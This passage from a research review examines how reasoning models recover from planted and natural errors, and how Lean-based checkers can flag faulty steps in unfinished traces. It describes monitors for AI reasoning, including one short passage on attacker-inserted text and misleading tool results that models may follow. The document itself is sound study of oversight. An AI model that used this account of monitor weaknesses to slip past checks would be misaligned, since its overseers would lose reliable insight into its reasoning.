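In most of these experiments, early changes did more harm than later ones. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through, 27.4% of those at the halfway point and 22.5% of those at three quarters. Von Recum and colleagues found a similar tendency. In Li and Goyal's tests, distractions did the most harm at the very beginning, before the model had restated the question. When they kept the model's opening paragraph, 13 of the 15 models recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average.

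*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide the most dramatic evidence that early errors spread, although nobody planted the errors. The researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and forced the model to answer at that point. If the forced answer was wrong, accuracy at the end of the trace was about 40% lower. Hard questions could explain some of this gap, because they make a wrong answer more likely at both points. The researchers sorted questions into three bands of difficulty, which only partly controls for this.

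They also ran a version with planted errors. They took the model's final written solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They put this text at the start of the model's thinking, followed by "Alternatively". With the unchanged solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 94.8% of questions correctly and Qwen3-8B 71.4%. With the altered one, accuracy fell to 28.5% and 37.0%, respectively. These drops are very large, but the planted text was a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, so the error was the kind a model makes at the end of its reasoning, even though it was placed at the start.

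The researchers' benchmark, LaBoR, uses more natural beginnings. Each of its 53 competition questions comes with a faulty first step that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote. The researchers kept only beginnings from which that model and a related 14-billion-parameter model both failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six questions, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing.

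In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about an error's position. They planted errors in GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, and found that late errors did the most damage. The table rearranges their results by the number of steps left after the error.

| Steps left | Altered step | Kind of error | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
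|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 4 | Wrong number | 14.6 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | Wrong number | 29.6 |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | Swapped operator | 17.9 |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | Wrong number | 51.7 |
| 0 | 3 of 3 | Swapped operator | 56.8 |
| 0 | 2 of 2 | Swapped operator | 44.0 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it approaches the answer. The table supports a simpler explanation, that a model can't repair an error if it has no steps left. A swapped operator in step 2 caused a fall of 17.9 points when a third step followed and 44.0 points when none did. The results omit the first step, so they can't show that errors there are harmless. The paper's appendix gives falls of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4. These are almost equal, which is hard to reconcile with the main results.

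Having room to recover doesn't fully explain the results, because Gemma followed more errors when it had more steps left. Extra steps help only if the model uses them to check its work; otherwise they give it more chances to build on the mistake. When Jia and Mu looked only at errors with three or four steps left, Gemma followed 29.4% of the early ones, 23.1% of the middle ones and 30.6% of the late ones, so the advantage of late errors disappeared. That comparison still mixes tasks of different difficulty.

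Reasoning training should make models more likely to use the space they have to correct an error before answering, and von Recum and colleagues' high recovery rates fit this. But the models in Liao and colleagues' experiment also had reasoning training and did badly. The one that lost more accuracy wrote about 1,100 tokens after the altered solution, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100. The kind of training matters too. Li and Goyal found that small models trained on AM-Thinking's correct solutions inherited its poor recovery, and that reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15% to 29%.

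Task difficulty can't explain why Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B differ so much on the same benchmark. Part of the gap arises because Jia and Mu never altered the last step, but Qwen2.5-7B also had much larger losses than Gemma at steps 2 and 3. The rest of the gap may come from the models or the prompts. Chain length probably contributes to the wider disagreement, because only the answer remains to be written after the last of four short steps, while several paragraphs can remain after the 90% mark of a long trace.

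The most likely explanation is that an error at any step does harm when the model doesn't recheck the affected result before answering. To test this, researchers could plant the same error at every step of the same traces and allow the model the same number of tokens after the error each time.

### Dropping weak beginnings

Liao and colleagues also used early text to save computation. For each question, a reasoning model wrote the first 512 tokens of 64 separate traces. A process reward model scored them, and the reasoning model finished only the best 16. The method then took the most common final answer. Compared with finishing all 64 traces, it used less than 30% of the tokens, and average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.1 percentage points across four models.

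This is encouraging for early monitoring, because the verifier saw only a small part of each trace. But a vote among 16 randomly chosen traces is often nearly as accurate as a vote among 64, so the main comparison doesn't show how much the scores contributed. Beginnings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. The method also tolerates mistakes by the verifier, because it can discard many good beginnings without harm as long as enough good ones remain, whereas a monitor that stops a single trace has no others to fall back on.

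### How planted errors differ from a model's own

A planted error usually contradicts what the model would have written. If someone changes 3 + 4 = 7 to 3 + 4 = 6, the model can still do the sum correctly. But if a model has misread the question, it will probably misread it again when it checks. Planted text can also seem unfamiliar to the model. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, another model added a correct step, and the original model still responded with "Wait" before accepting it. Some of the doubt after a planted error may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar writing.

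In the most direct comparison, Phan and colleagues planted an arithmetic error at the start of the thinking for GSM8K questions. In 55% to 78% of cases, the three DeepSeek-R1 models they tested ended their thinking with a wrong result but then gave the right answer. In one example, a planted 3 + 4 = 6 led to a total of $20 in the thinking, but the model correctly answered $18. The DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder MATH-500.

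Unaltered traces rarely reached a right answer after wrong thinking. Phan and colleagues give a recovery rate of at most 1.9%, but that is a share of all traces, most of which had no wrong thinking to recover from. Among traces whose thinking was wrong, their figures imply that between 0% and 11% still ended with the right answer, depending on the model and benchmark. Even 11% is far below the recovery rate for planted errors.

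The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who made the error, because models make their own errors mostly on questions they find hard, while Phan and colleagues planted errors in both easy and hard questions. Most of the other experiments have a stronger bias, since they keep only questions that the model had already solved. von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so the larger models probably found many of them easy. Natural failures are most common on the questions that this rule removes. When Zhu and colleagues resampled natural failures from just before the error, most still failed. High recovery from planted errors is therefore a poor reason to leave a naturally failing trace running.

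Planted errors are a more realistic test of cases where the wrong text comes from outside the model. Jia and Mu mention faulty tool results, misleading documents, the work of other agents and text inserted by an attacker. Their experiments are direct evidence about these cases, at least for questions the model could otherwise solve. A monitor could use the results to decide how closely to check what the model does after it reads such material. Gemma would need very close checking on hard arithmetic, where it followed a false number about two times in three.

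## What Lean can say about an unfinished formal proof

The experiments so far relied on people, language models or known answers to judge whether a step was wrong. When a model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, a program can check the steps instead. Unfinished Lean proofs therefore show how well a monitor could predict the outcome if it could check steps almost perfectly.

### How Lean works

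A Lean proof starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove, and a list of assumptions the proof may use. The writer then enters commands called tactics. A tactic either fails or replaces the goal with new goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

*Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (Yin and Gao, 2025) gives an example of a proof with two tactics. The goal is to show that anything in both set s and set u is in both set t and set u, assuming that every member of s is also in t. The first tactic takes an arbitrary x, adds the assumption that x is in both s and u, and changes the goal to showing that x is in both t and u. The second tactic finishes the proof from the assumptions, since x is in s and therefore in t, and x is also in u. Applying a tactic took an average of 0.12 seconds in the paper's experiments, so a prover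 (a program that searches for proofs) can try many.

As the tactics run, they build a full record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. A part of Lean called the kernel checks this record. The kernel is kept small to leave less room for bugs, and it doesn't rely on the tactics being correct. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic can therefore at worst cause a confusing error message, not a false theorem.

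The placeholder "sorry" lets people check a proof's outline before they fill in its gaps. It closes any goal, and Lean accepts the result with a warning. A mathematician can state three lemmas, write "sorry" in place of their proofs, and have Lean check that the theorem follows from them. A finished proof can't contain "sorry", because "sorry" relies on an axiom that can prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any "sorry" hidden in a lemma. Without this check, an incomplete proof can pass as finished. *LeanTree* (2025) points out that the search command "apply?" has the same effect as "sorry", and that two published AI proofs of Putnam problems were incomplete because they used it.

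### What an accepted step proves

Suppose Lean accepts a tactic that replaces goal G with new goals G₁ to Gₙ. This establishes that

if G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ are all proved, then G is proved.

*Designing a Theorem Prover*, which describes an older proof assistant, defines a valid tactic in the same way. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) states the converse, that if G is provable then the new goals are provable too, as a separate property. Some tactics don't have this property.

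For example, the goal "2 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 4" is true because its first half is true. Proving either half is enough to prove an "or" statement, so Lean has a tactic called "left" that keeps the first half as the new goal and one called "right" that keeps the second. If the prover chooses "right", Lean accepts the step, because a proof of 5 ≤ 4 would prove the original statement. But 5 ≤ 4 is false, so the proof can't be completed from there, even though every step so far is valid.

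A perfect step checker would pass this prefix. Lean would accept the whole proof, with a warning, if the prover wrote "sorry" for the missing part. If the prover has to continue from 5 ≤ 4, its chance of success is 0. As with the dead branch in the 24 Game, though, it may be able to go back and choose "left" instead.

Dead ends can also look like progress. *Nazrin* (2026) discusses goals that share an unknown value. To prove that some whole number x satisfies x − 2 = 0, a prover can split the task into choosing x and proving the equation. If it chooses 5, it closes one of the two goals, but the other becomes 5 − 2 = 0, which is false. A monitor that counted open goals would rate this as an improvement.

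*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses an idealised model in which the chance of success rises with every error-free step and falls to 0 at the first error. In both of these examples, the chance of success falls without any error.

### Counterexamples and disproofs

One way to detect a dead end is to show that the remaining goal is false. Lean has a tactic that can check a goal as simple as 5 ≤ 4 by calculation. For harder goals, a prover can look for a counterexample. Older tools, such as "plausible" in Lean, search by random testing or with general-purpose constraint solvers, but they work poorly on more abstract mathematics.

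In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose a counterexample and then prove in Lean that it works. They made practice problems by removing assumptions from proved theorems. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" would become "every prime is odd", which fails for 2. Any counterexample has to violate the removed assumption, so the model earned partial credit for proving that its candidate did. The method produced about 575,000 problems, though some may have no counterexample because the theorem didn't need the removed assumption. On three tasks, one of which was checking reasoning steps, the trained model's success rate on the first attempt was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the best existing model's.

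In *Aristotle* (2025), the company Harmonic describes a prover that can also spend part of its search trying to prove each goal's negation, so that it can drop false goals. Disproving 5 ≤ 4 rules out only that branch, since the original statement is still true.

A disproof must account for the assumptions as well as the goal. In a proof by contradiction, the assumptions are supposed to contradict one another, and once they do, Lean can prove anything from them, including 5 ≤ 4. To show that a branch cannot be proved, the prover therefore has to refute the claim that the assumptions imply the goal. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts the model to put every assumption inside the negation and forbids it to switch to a disproof just because the proof seems too hard.

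If a search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the goal remains undecided. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's AlphaProof by having it try to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements. Some attempts ran out of time, and a timeout doesn't show whether the statement is false or the prover is too weak. Some systems instead ask a language model, as *Hilbert* (2025) does to judge whether a proposed subgoal is correct. This is quick but doesn't prove the answer.

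### LeanProgress

When a prover can neither prove nor disprove a goal, it needs an estimate of how promising the goal is. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain in a proof.

To get training data, the researchers ran an existing prover on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and from a second collection. When the prover found several proofs of the same theorem, they kept the shortest. They labelled each state in a proof with the number of steps left, so the state after two steps of a five-step proof got the label 3. Most proofs were very short, and the average was 2.47 steps. To raise the average, they kept only 1% of the data from proofs of up to five steps and all the data from proofs of more than 20, which brought it to 10.1.

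The model has 1.3 billion parameters, and training minimised the squared error of its predictions. If three steps remain, the squared error is 4 for a prediction of 5 and 100 for a prediction of 13. On 8,820 test states from other theorems, the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps 62.5% of the time when it received only the current state, and 75.8% when it also received the earlier tactics. With the earlier tactics, the average error across all predictions was 3.15 steps, so the wrong predictions must have been off by about 13 steps on average.

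The researchers then used the predictions to guide a search. The search repeatedly picks the most promising unfinished state and tries new tactics there. Normally, it ranks states by P, which measures how probable the tactic-writing model considered the tactics that led there. LeanProgress uses

score = α × N + (1 − α) × P

where N is higher when the model predicts fewer remaining steps, and α sets how much weight this prediction gets.

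| Weight on predicted progress (α) | Mathlib test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The prediction helped when it was used to adjust the usual ranking, but it worked poorly on its own. One likely reason is that all the training states came from successful proofs, so none was a dead end, and the model can only output a number of steps. Given the false goal 5 ≤ 4, it might well predict that one step remains, because the goal looks like many that a single tactic can close. George and colleagues don't test this explanation.

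Other provers are also trained on failures. Harmonic trained Aristotle's estimates on proved states and on nearby states that the prover had disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. Some of the unproved states may be provable, so their labels are uncertain, much like labels from a small number of rollouts.

AlphaProof, like LeanProgress, estimates the number of tactics still needed. If two subgoals need 3 and 7 more tactics, its target is 7, the length of the longer branch, not the total of 10. The estimate reflects the hardest part of the proof, but it measures difficulty rather than the probability of success.

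A model can also learn a lot about individual steps without becoming useful for search. In *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, Choudhary (2026) trained a small model to predict the state a tactic would produce. It picked the real next state from 17 candidates from the same theorem 50% of the time, compared with 32% for a model trained by a rival method. When Choudhary used the small model's scores to decide which states a prover should explore first, the prover solved an average of 282 out of 987 theorems, fewer than the 308 it solved using only the tactic-writing model's probabilities. With scores from an untrained version of the small model, it solved an average of 304.

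The experiment covers only one small model and one prover, but the dead-end example suggests why this could happen. The tactic "right" should produce exactly the state 5 ≤ 4, so a model that rewards predictable results would score it highly.

### Checked outlines and subgoals

Newer provers often write an outline and then work on its gaps. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that does this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model. The system first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it writes an informal plan and turns it into a Lean outline, in which "sorry" may appear only in the proposed lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas would prove the goal, and the system then works on each lemma in the same way.

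LEAP keeps the results in a graph. It needs only one successful plan for each goal, but it must prove every lemma that plan depends on. When plans share a lemma, LEAP has to prove it only once. On a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, LEAP solved 83.3% of the basic problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones. Without shared lemmas, the figures were 73.3% and 40.0%.

Sharing works because a proved lemma stays proved. *ProofEvolve* (2026) also keeps proved fragments from attempts that never finish. *VERITAS* (2026) keeps the part of a failed proof before the first error Lean reports and uses it as a new starting point. But a correct beginning can still fail to lead to a complete proof, so a critic model scores it from 0 to 1, and the system drops it if the critic judges it infeasible.

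*Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids a learned critic by rewarding a search for each subgoal that the search itself proposes and proves. The reward is based on real proofs, but a search could earn it by proving easy facts that don't help prove the theorem.

An outline can also be valid without making progress. In one LEAP test, the model expanded the definitions in a goal to get a lemma, then reversed the expansion and proposed the original goal as the next lemma. Lean accepted this because a statement implies itself. The system repeated these steps until it used up its search budget.

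To prevent this, LEAP normally has a language model review each outline. The reviewer judges whether the lemmas are relevant, are easier than the goal, and offer a plausible route to a proof. With the reviewer, LEAP solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. On one of the hardest, it succeeded within two attempts with the reviewer and failed in all eight without it. That comparison covers only one problem, but the repeated outline shows the kind of mistake that Lean's own check can't catch.

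Lean can check with near certainty whether a proof written in its language is valid, though ordinary prose would first need translation. It now checks AI proofs of open problems, including one described in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). The main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which Lean's manual treats as a separate question from whether the proof is valid. But predicting whether a prover will finish a partial proof still relies on learned scores and language models' judgements, as it does for ordinary text. Lean has an advantage here only when the prover disproves what remains, because the monitor can then rule out that branch.

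## Translating informal steps into Lean to check them

Reasoning models mostly write ordinary prose, so a monitor needs autoformalization, the automatic translation of prose into formal language, before it can use Lean. Lean checks only the translation, so it may correctly accept a claim that does not appear in the model's reasoning.

Usually, a program or language model splits the text into steps, a language model restates each step as a formal claim, an automated prover tries to prove the claim, and the monitor reads the result. The claim normally includes the step's context, in the form "if these earlier facts hold, then this new fact holds". In the pencil problem, the opening line of Trace A would become "if there are 12 boxes of 8 pencils, there are 86 pencils", which Lean can refute. The opening line of Trace B should become "if there are 12 boxes of 8 pencils, there are 12 + 8 pencils",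 which Lean can also refute. Translating only the equation in that line would miss the error, because the equation itself is true.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

The result is "proved" if Lean accepts a proof of the claim and "refuted" if it accepts a disproof. Otherwise the claim stays undecided, like the unresolved goals in the previous section.

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first sets aside any translation that a language model rates below 0.6 for faithfulness to the text. It then tries to prove the claim and, if that fails, to prove its negation. Only a proof of the negation counts against the text. If both attempts fail, the system attributes the failure to the prover.

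A sound step can easily go unproved because the translator left out an assumption, Lean's library lacks a definition, or the prover is too weak. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and the prover fails on all of these and on 15% of the sound ones. In 1,000 steps, it would fail on 50 wrong steps and about 143 sound ones, so only 26% of the failures would be on wrong steps. If its failures were independent, about 80% of flawless ten-step solutions would contain at least one unproved step.

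A refutation is much stronger evidence, but it also depends on the translation. The step "x² is positive" is sound if an earlier line rules out x = 0. If the translator drops that line, Lean can refute the claim with x = 0.

### Safe, an early system without refutations

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate each step of a maths solution into Lean, and a prover with 7 billion parameters then tried up to 16 times to prove it. Each step got one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. *Safe* never tries to prove that a step is false, so a false step gets the same label as a sound step that is too hard for the prover.

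Because the labels are so noisy, Safe judges them as a sequence rather than acting on each one. It trains a very small neural network to predict from the whole sequence whether the final answer is right, then combines this prediction with the score from a process reward model. The resulting score therefore estimates whether the final answer is right, even though Lean is used to check whether the steps are valid.

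The researchers tested Safe by having it pick one of five answers. On MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the label-reading network picked a correct answer 55.1% of the time, compared with 50.5% for majority voting and 58.1% for the Math-Shepherd verifier. The full system reached 60.0%, but combining Math-Shepherd with a reward model that scores whole answers reached 59.6%, so most of that gain may come from combining two scoring methods. On answers from DeepSeek-Math, Safe beat the same combination by a larger margin, 2.3 points.

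Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 formal claims from solutions to 500 problems. The prover proved 81.2% of them overall and 72.3% of the geometry claims. Some of the unproved claims must be false, so these figures don't show how often the prover fails on sound steps. Checking a step took roughly four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a process reward model.

### Two ways a correct proof can mislead

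Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe two mismatches that can make a successful Lean proof misleading.

First, the prover may check a different inference from the one in the text. Suppose a solution says that x = 2, so x² = 5, so x is positive. A prover can show that x is positive directly from x = 2, without using the false step. Similarly, when Cabral and colleagues let the prover in their system use any earlier result, it proved the third lemma of one argument from the first, although the text had derived it from the second. ProofFlow prevents this by working out which earlier steps each step relies on and giving the prover only those.

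The other mismatch is in meaning. A translation can compile and have a proof even if it drops or adds an assumption, reverses an implication or weakens the conclusion. Reducing Trace B's opening line to 12 + 8 = 20 is an example.

### How FaithSieve works

FaithSieve first uses a language model to cut the proof into smaller inferences, because one numbered step often substitutes a value, derives a fact and changes the goal. The model is instructed not to correct anything while doing this, even a wrong constant. Two experts checked 50 of these decompositions and found that 43 preserved the proof's first error, or its correctness if it had no errors.

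For each inference, FaithSieve records the facts available beforehand, the current goal and what the inference changes. An olympiad proof has about 16 inferences on average, too many to check them all in Lean, so a language model gives each one a suspicion score from 0 to 1. FaithSieve takes the earliest inference that scores above 0.6, along with up to six before it, and writes out what each would have to establish. It uses a new fact as a premise only after checking it. In a sample of 25 flawed proofs, the suspicious inferences included the first error in 23.

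FaithSieve sends purely numerical claims to a calculator program. For other claims, a language model writes a Lean statement and revises it until it compiles. FaithSieve then scores how well the statement matches the text. If the score is high enough, a prover gets ten minutes to prove the claim or, if the inference looked suspicious, to refute it. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it, such as a refutation. If there is no such step, a language model weighs everything collected and decides.

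In one example, a solution derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. FaithSieve kept both equations as assumptions, and Lean proved that a is not 4/3. The paper's commentary gives 4/5 as the correct value, but this is also wrong, since adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean proof, which shows only that a is not 4/3.

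The faithfulness score is

S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions, and C does the same for the conclusion. A language model rates each assumption and each part of the conclusion from 0 (missing or changed) to 1 (same meaning), and FaithSieve averages each set of ratings. H is the average of five broader ratings of whether the statement is about the same inference, involves the same objects, keeps the direction of the implication, keeps assumptions as assumptions and conclusions as conclusions, and has substantial content.

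Suppose the text claims that 12 boxes of 8 pencils hold 12 + 8 pencils. A translation that keeps only one of the two assumptions has P = 0.5. If C = 1 and H = 0.9, then S = √0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.64. A translation that drops both assumptions scores 0, however well it states the conclusion. The statement must also pass separate checks on direction, roles and conclusion, so a translation that proves the converse fails even if its average is good. The error in the text could still go undetected if FaithSieve extracted only "12 + 8 = 20" from Trace B, because the claim would go to the calculator, which would pass it without a faithfulness score.

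The score is also fairly lenient. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the text they were translated from. FaithSieve had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Filtering therefore raised the share of faithful statements only from 85% to 89%. Some of the 13 were trivial, while others added assumptions or weakened the conclusion.

### Fewer false alarms, but no more flawed proofs caught

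Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and on 200 university problems. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each flawed proof. They compared FaithSieve with a direct judge that read the whole proof and named the first wrong step, using GPT-5.4 for both. Exact accuracy is the share of proofs judged correctly, which means naming the first wrong step in a flawed proof and flagging nothing in a correct one.

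| Problems | Judge | Exact accuracy | Flawed proofs flagged | Right step named | Correct proofs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Direct | 72.3% | 189 of 197 | 133 of 197 | 33 of 153 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 81.4% | 189 of 197 | 146 of 197 | 14 of 153 |
| University | Direct | 75.0% | 66 of 70 | 42 of 70 | 22 of 130 |
| University | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 64 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 9 of 130 |

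FaithSieve flagged no more of the flawed proofs than the direct judge did, but it raised fewer than half as many false alarms and located errors somewhat better. Fewer false alarms would be valuable in a monitor that stops traces. The gain varied by subject. In linear algebra, FaithSieve scored 100% and the direct judge 87.5%, but both scored 80% in convex optimisation, which had only 20 problems.

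The direct judge is a weak baseline because its prompt asked for only a label, with no written reasoning. However, a more elaborate setup with two critics and an adjudicator did little better, reaching 76.0% on the university problems. FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as the direct judge. To test whether this extra computation explains the gain, the researchers gave text-only judges similar budgets on 200 arithmetic, object-tracking and bracket-matching problems, using a model with 9 billion parameters. FaithSieve scored 61.0%, a text-only system that used 83% as many tokens scored 55.5%, and a vote among 241 direct verdicts scored 51.0%. The model's extended thinking was off in these controls, so it is unclear how FaithSieve compares with a judge that reasons at length.

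Removing parts of the system on the olympiad problems shows where its exact accuracy comes from:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small inferences, reviewed only in prose | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Faithfulness filter off or loosened | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| No small inferences | 60.9% | 62.3% |

The smaller model gained mostly from splitting the proof into small pieces, while GPT-5.4 gained mostly from the formal checks. Without the faithfulness filter, GPT-5.4 with formal checks did slightly worse than the direct judge. That large drop is hard to reconcile with the expert review, in which the filter rejected only 7 of 20 unfaithful statements. The test also loosened a second threshold, for confidence in the translation, which may explain part of the drop.

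### Translators that correct the mistake

A monitor most needs a faithful translation when the written proof is wrong. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, planted errors in written proofs and had seven models translate the proofs into Lean. In one case, they changed "rewrite 4 as 2²" to "rewrite 4 as 5²", and a model still wrote 4 = 2² in Lean. Lean would accept the corrected step, so the monitor would miss the error.

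When translating proofs into Lean, four provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved a deliberately changed number or symbol in only 6.3% of cases on average. ProofFlow and ProofBridge, two systems built for translating proofs, preserved it in 26.1% and 41.8% of cases. These figures exclude translations in which the changed item couldn't be found. When the justification for a step was deleted instead, the models filled the gap themselves in 57% to 86% of cases on one of the two benchmarks.

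The problem is probably smaller for a carefully designed checker than it was in this test. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages models to repair errors, and the four provers had been trained to find proofs rather than translate them. The planted errors were also in otherwise correct proofs, so a model could often infer the original text.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from natural mistakes. The system checks proofs that students are still writing and explains Lean's results in ordinary language. Experts reviewed the proofs that 23 students in a linear algebra course wrote during study sessions. When translating steps into Lean, the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 wrong ones (19%). It translated 97% of all steps faithfully, but it failed far more often on the wrong steps, which a monitor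 most needs to catch.

In twelve of these failures, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that left two matrices with sizes that can't be multiplied. Lean rejects such a statement before anyone tries to prove it. The translator kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, and so corrected the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve it. FaithSieve also revises its statements until they compile, so it could make the same correction unless its faithfulness score catches the change.

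LeanSide also raised false alarms. It rejected 40 of 1,020 correct, faithfully translated steps (4%), sometimes because the prover lacked a lemma it needed and sometimes because the student hadn't said whether a new symbol stood for a matrix or a number. It reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs (20%).

### Having the model write the formal steps

Another approach is to have the reasoning model write a formal version of each step itself, so that a separate translator doesn't have to infer what the step means. Chen, Zhou and Zhang tried this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles (*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, 2026).

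The model first had to write full Lean proofs alongside the prose. It got the right answer and passed every check on only 13.8% of hard puzzles and 4.4% of an even harder set. The proofs that compiled usually consisted of a single general-purpose command, "simp", which tells Lean to simplify the goal automatically. Such a proof can confirm the conclusion, but it provides almost no information about the individual steps.

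Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. For each step, the model writes a short record with an identifier, the earlier facts it uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion in logical notation. A program turns each record into a small claim, and a prover checks it. During training, a right answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. In the table, "sound" means that the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning valid.

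| Training | Right answer, hard | Sound, hard | Right answer, harder | Sound, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Structured records (PRoSFI) | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

According to the paper's text, asking for full Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness, but its figures show this only on the harder set. The structured records have a clear advantage on both sets. The puzzles are an easy case for this method, though, because the prompt already gives the premises in logical notation. A model working from an ordinary question would have to translate the premises too, and a mistake in that translation would affect every later check.

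### Using Lean to label training data

*LeanPRM* used Lean to label the proofs its verifiers learned from, but the verifiers themselves read only prose. Claude models wrote proofs for about 17,800 theorem statements, pairing each prose step with the Lean code that carries it out. The models had one attempt and didn't see Lean's output, because they might otherwise have fixed the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect. Since each step is paired with code, a failure in Lean can be traced to a particular prose step, which the labels treat as the first error.

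Here too, the Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model reads Lean's error message. If the problem is a syntax error, the model tries once to repair it. Otherwise, it classifies the failure. To test this process, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. It rejected only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

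Many of the bad labels came from failures in the use of Lean, such as applying an equation in the wrong direction. The judge considered 77% to 93% of the steps flagged for such failures sound. The researchers removed the proofs with these failures, which made up about a third of the incorrect ones. After this and other filtering, 10,634 proofs remained, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 contain an error. Together they have 152,005 labelled steps. The labels are still noisy. In each of the two largest remaining classes of error, the judge considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

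The verifiers trained by reinforcement learning. For a flawed proof, the reward is

r = 0.7 × (share of correct steps passed × share of incorrect steps flagged) + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares means that a verifier can't earn the first part by giving every step of a partly correct proof the same label. If the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong and the verifier flags only the last, it earns 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65.

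Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 held-out proofs. After training, it did so in 74.7%, compared with 60.3% when the same model was trained on the human labels in PRM800K instead. Part of this gain may come from learning the pipeline's conventions, because the same pipeline produced the held-out proofs. An 8-billion-parameter version also improved on two outside benchmarks of difficult proofs, by 14 and 9 points, but hardly changed on ProcessBench and PRMBench. It is unclear how much Lean contributed to the gains, because PRM800K consists of short solutions and the researchers didn't train a verifier on their own proofs with labels from a language model.

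Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoid translation entirely. Their method, FoVer, takes solutions that models wrote in formal notation and uses the Z3 solver or Isabelle, another proof assistant, to label each step. For example, suppose the given facts are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and a step claims that C follows from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds a case in which both premises hold but C is false, so FoVer labels the step "incorrect", even though C follows from the given facts.

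FoVer produced 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, from logic problems and grade-school maths. Training on this formal data helped verifiers judge prose. On single steps in ProcessBench, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.67 to 0.77 for one based on Llama 3.1 8B. When the verifiers picked among seven answers to maths problems, accuracy rose by less than 2 points on average. FoVer's labels should be cleaner than LeanPRM's because its formal steps don't have to match any prose, but LeanPRM's proofs are much closer to what a verifier of advanced mathematics has to read.

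### Which systems could check an unfinished trace

Of these systems, only LeanSide was built for unfinished solutions. The others check or learn from complete ones, and some need the solution's ending to work.

| System | When the formal tool runs | Main obstacle to live use |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | While checking | Expects some later step to use each result |
| Safe | While checking | Learned its score from finished solutions |
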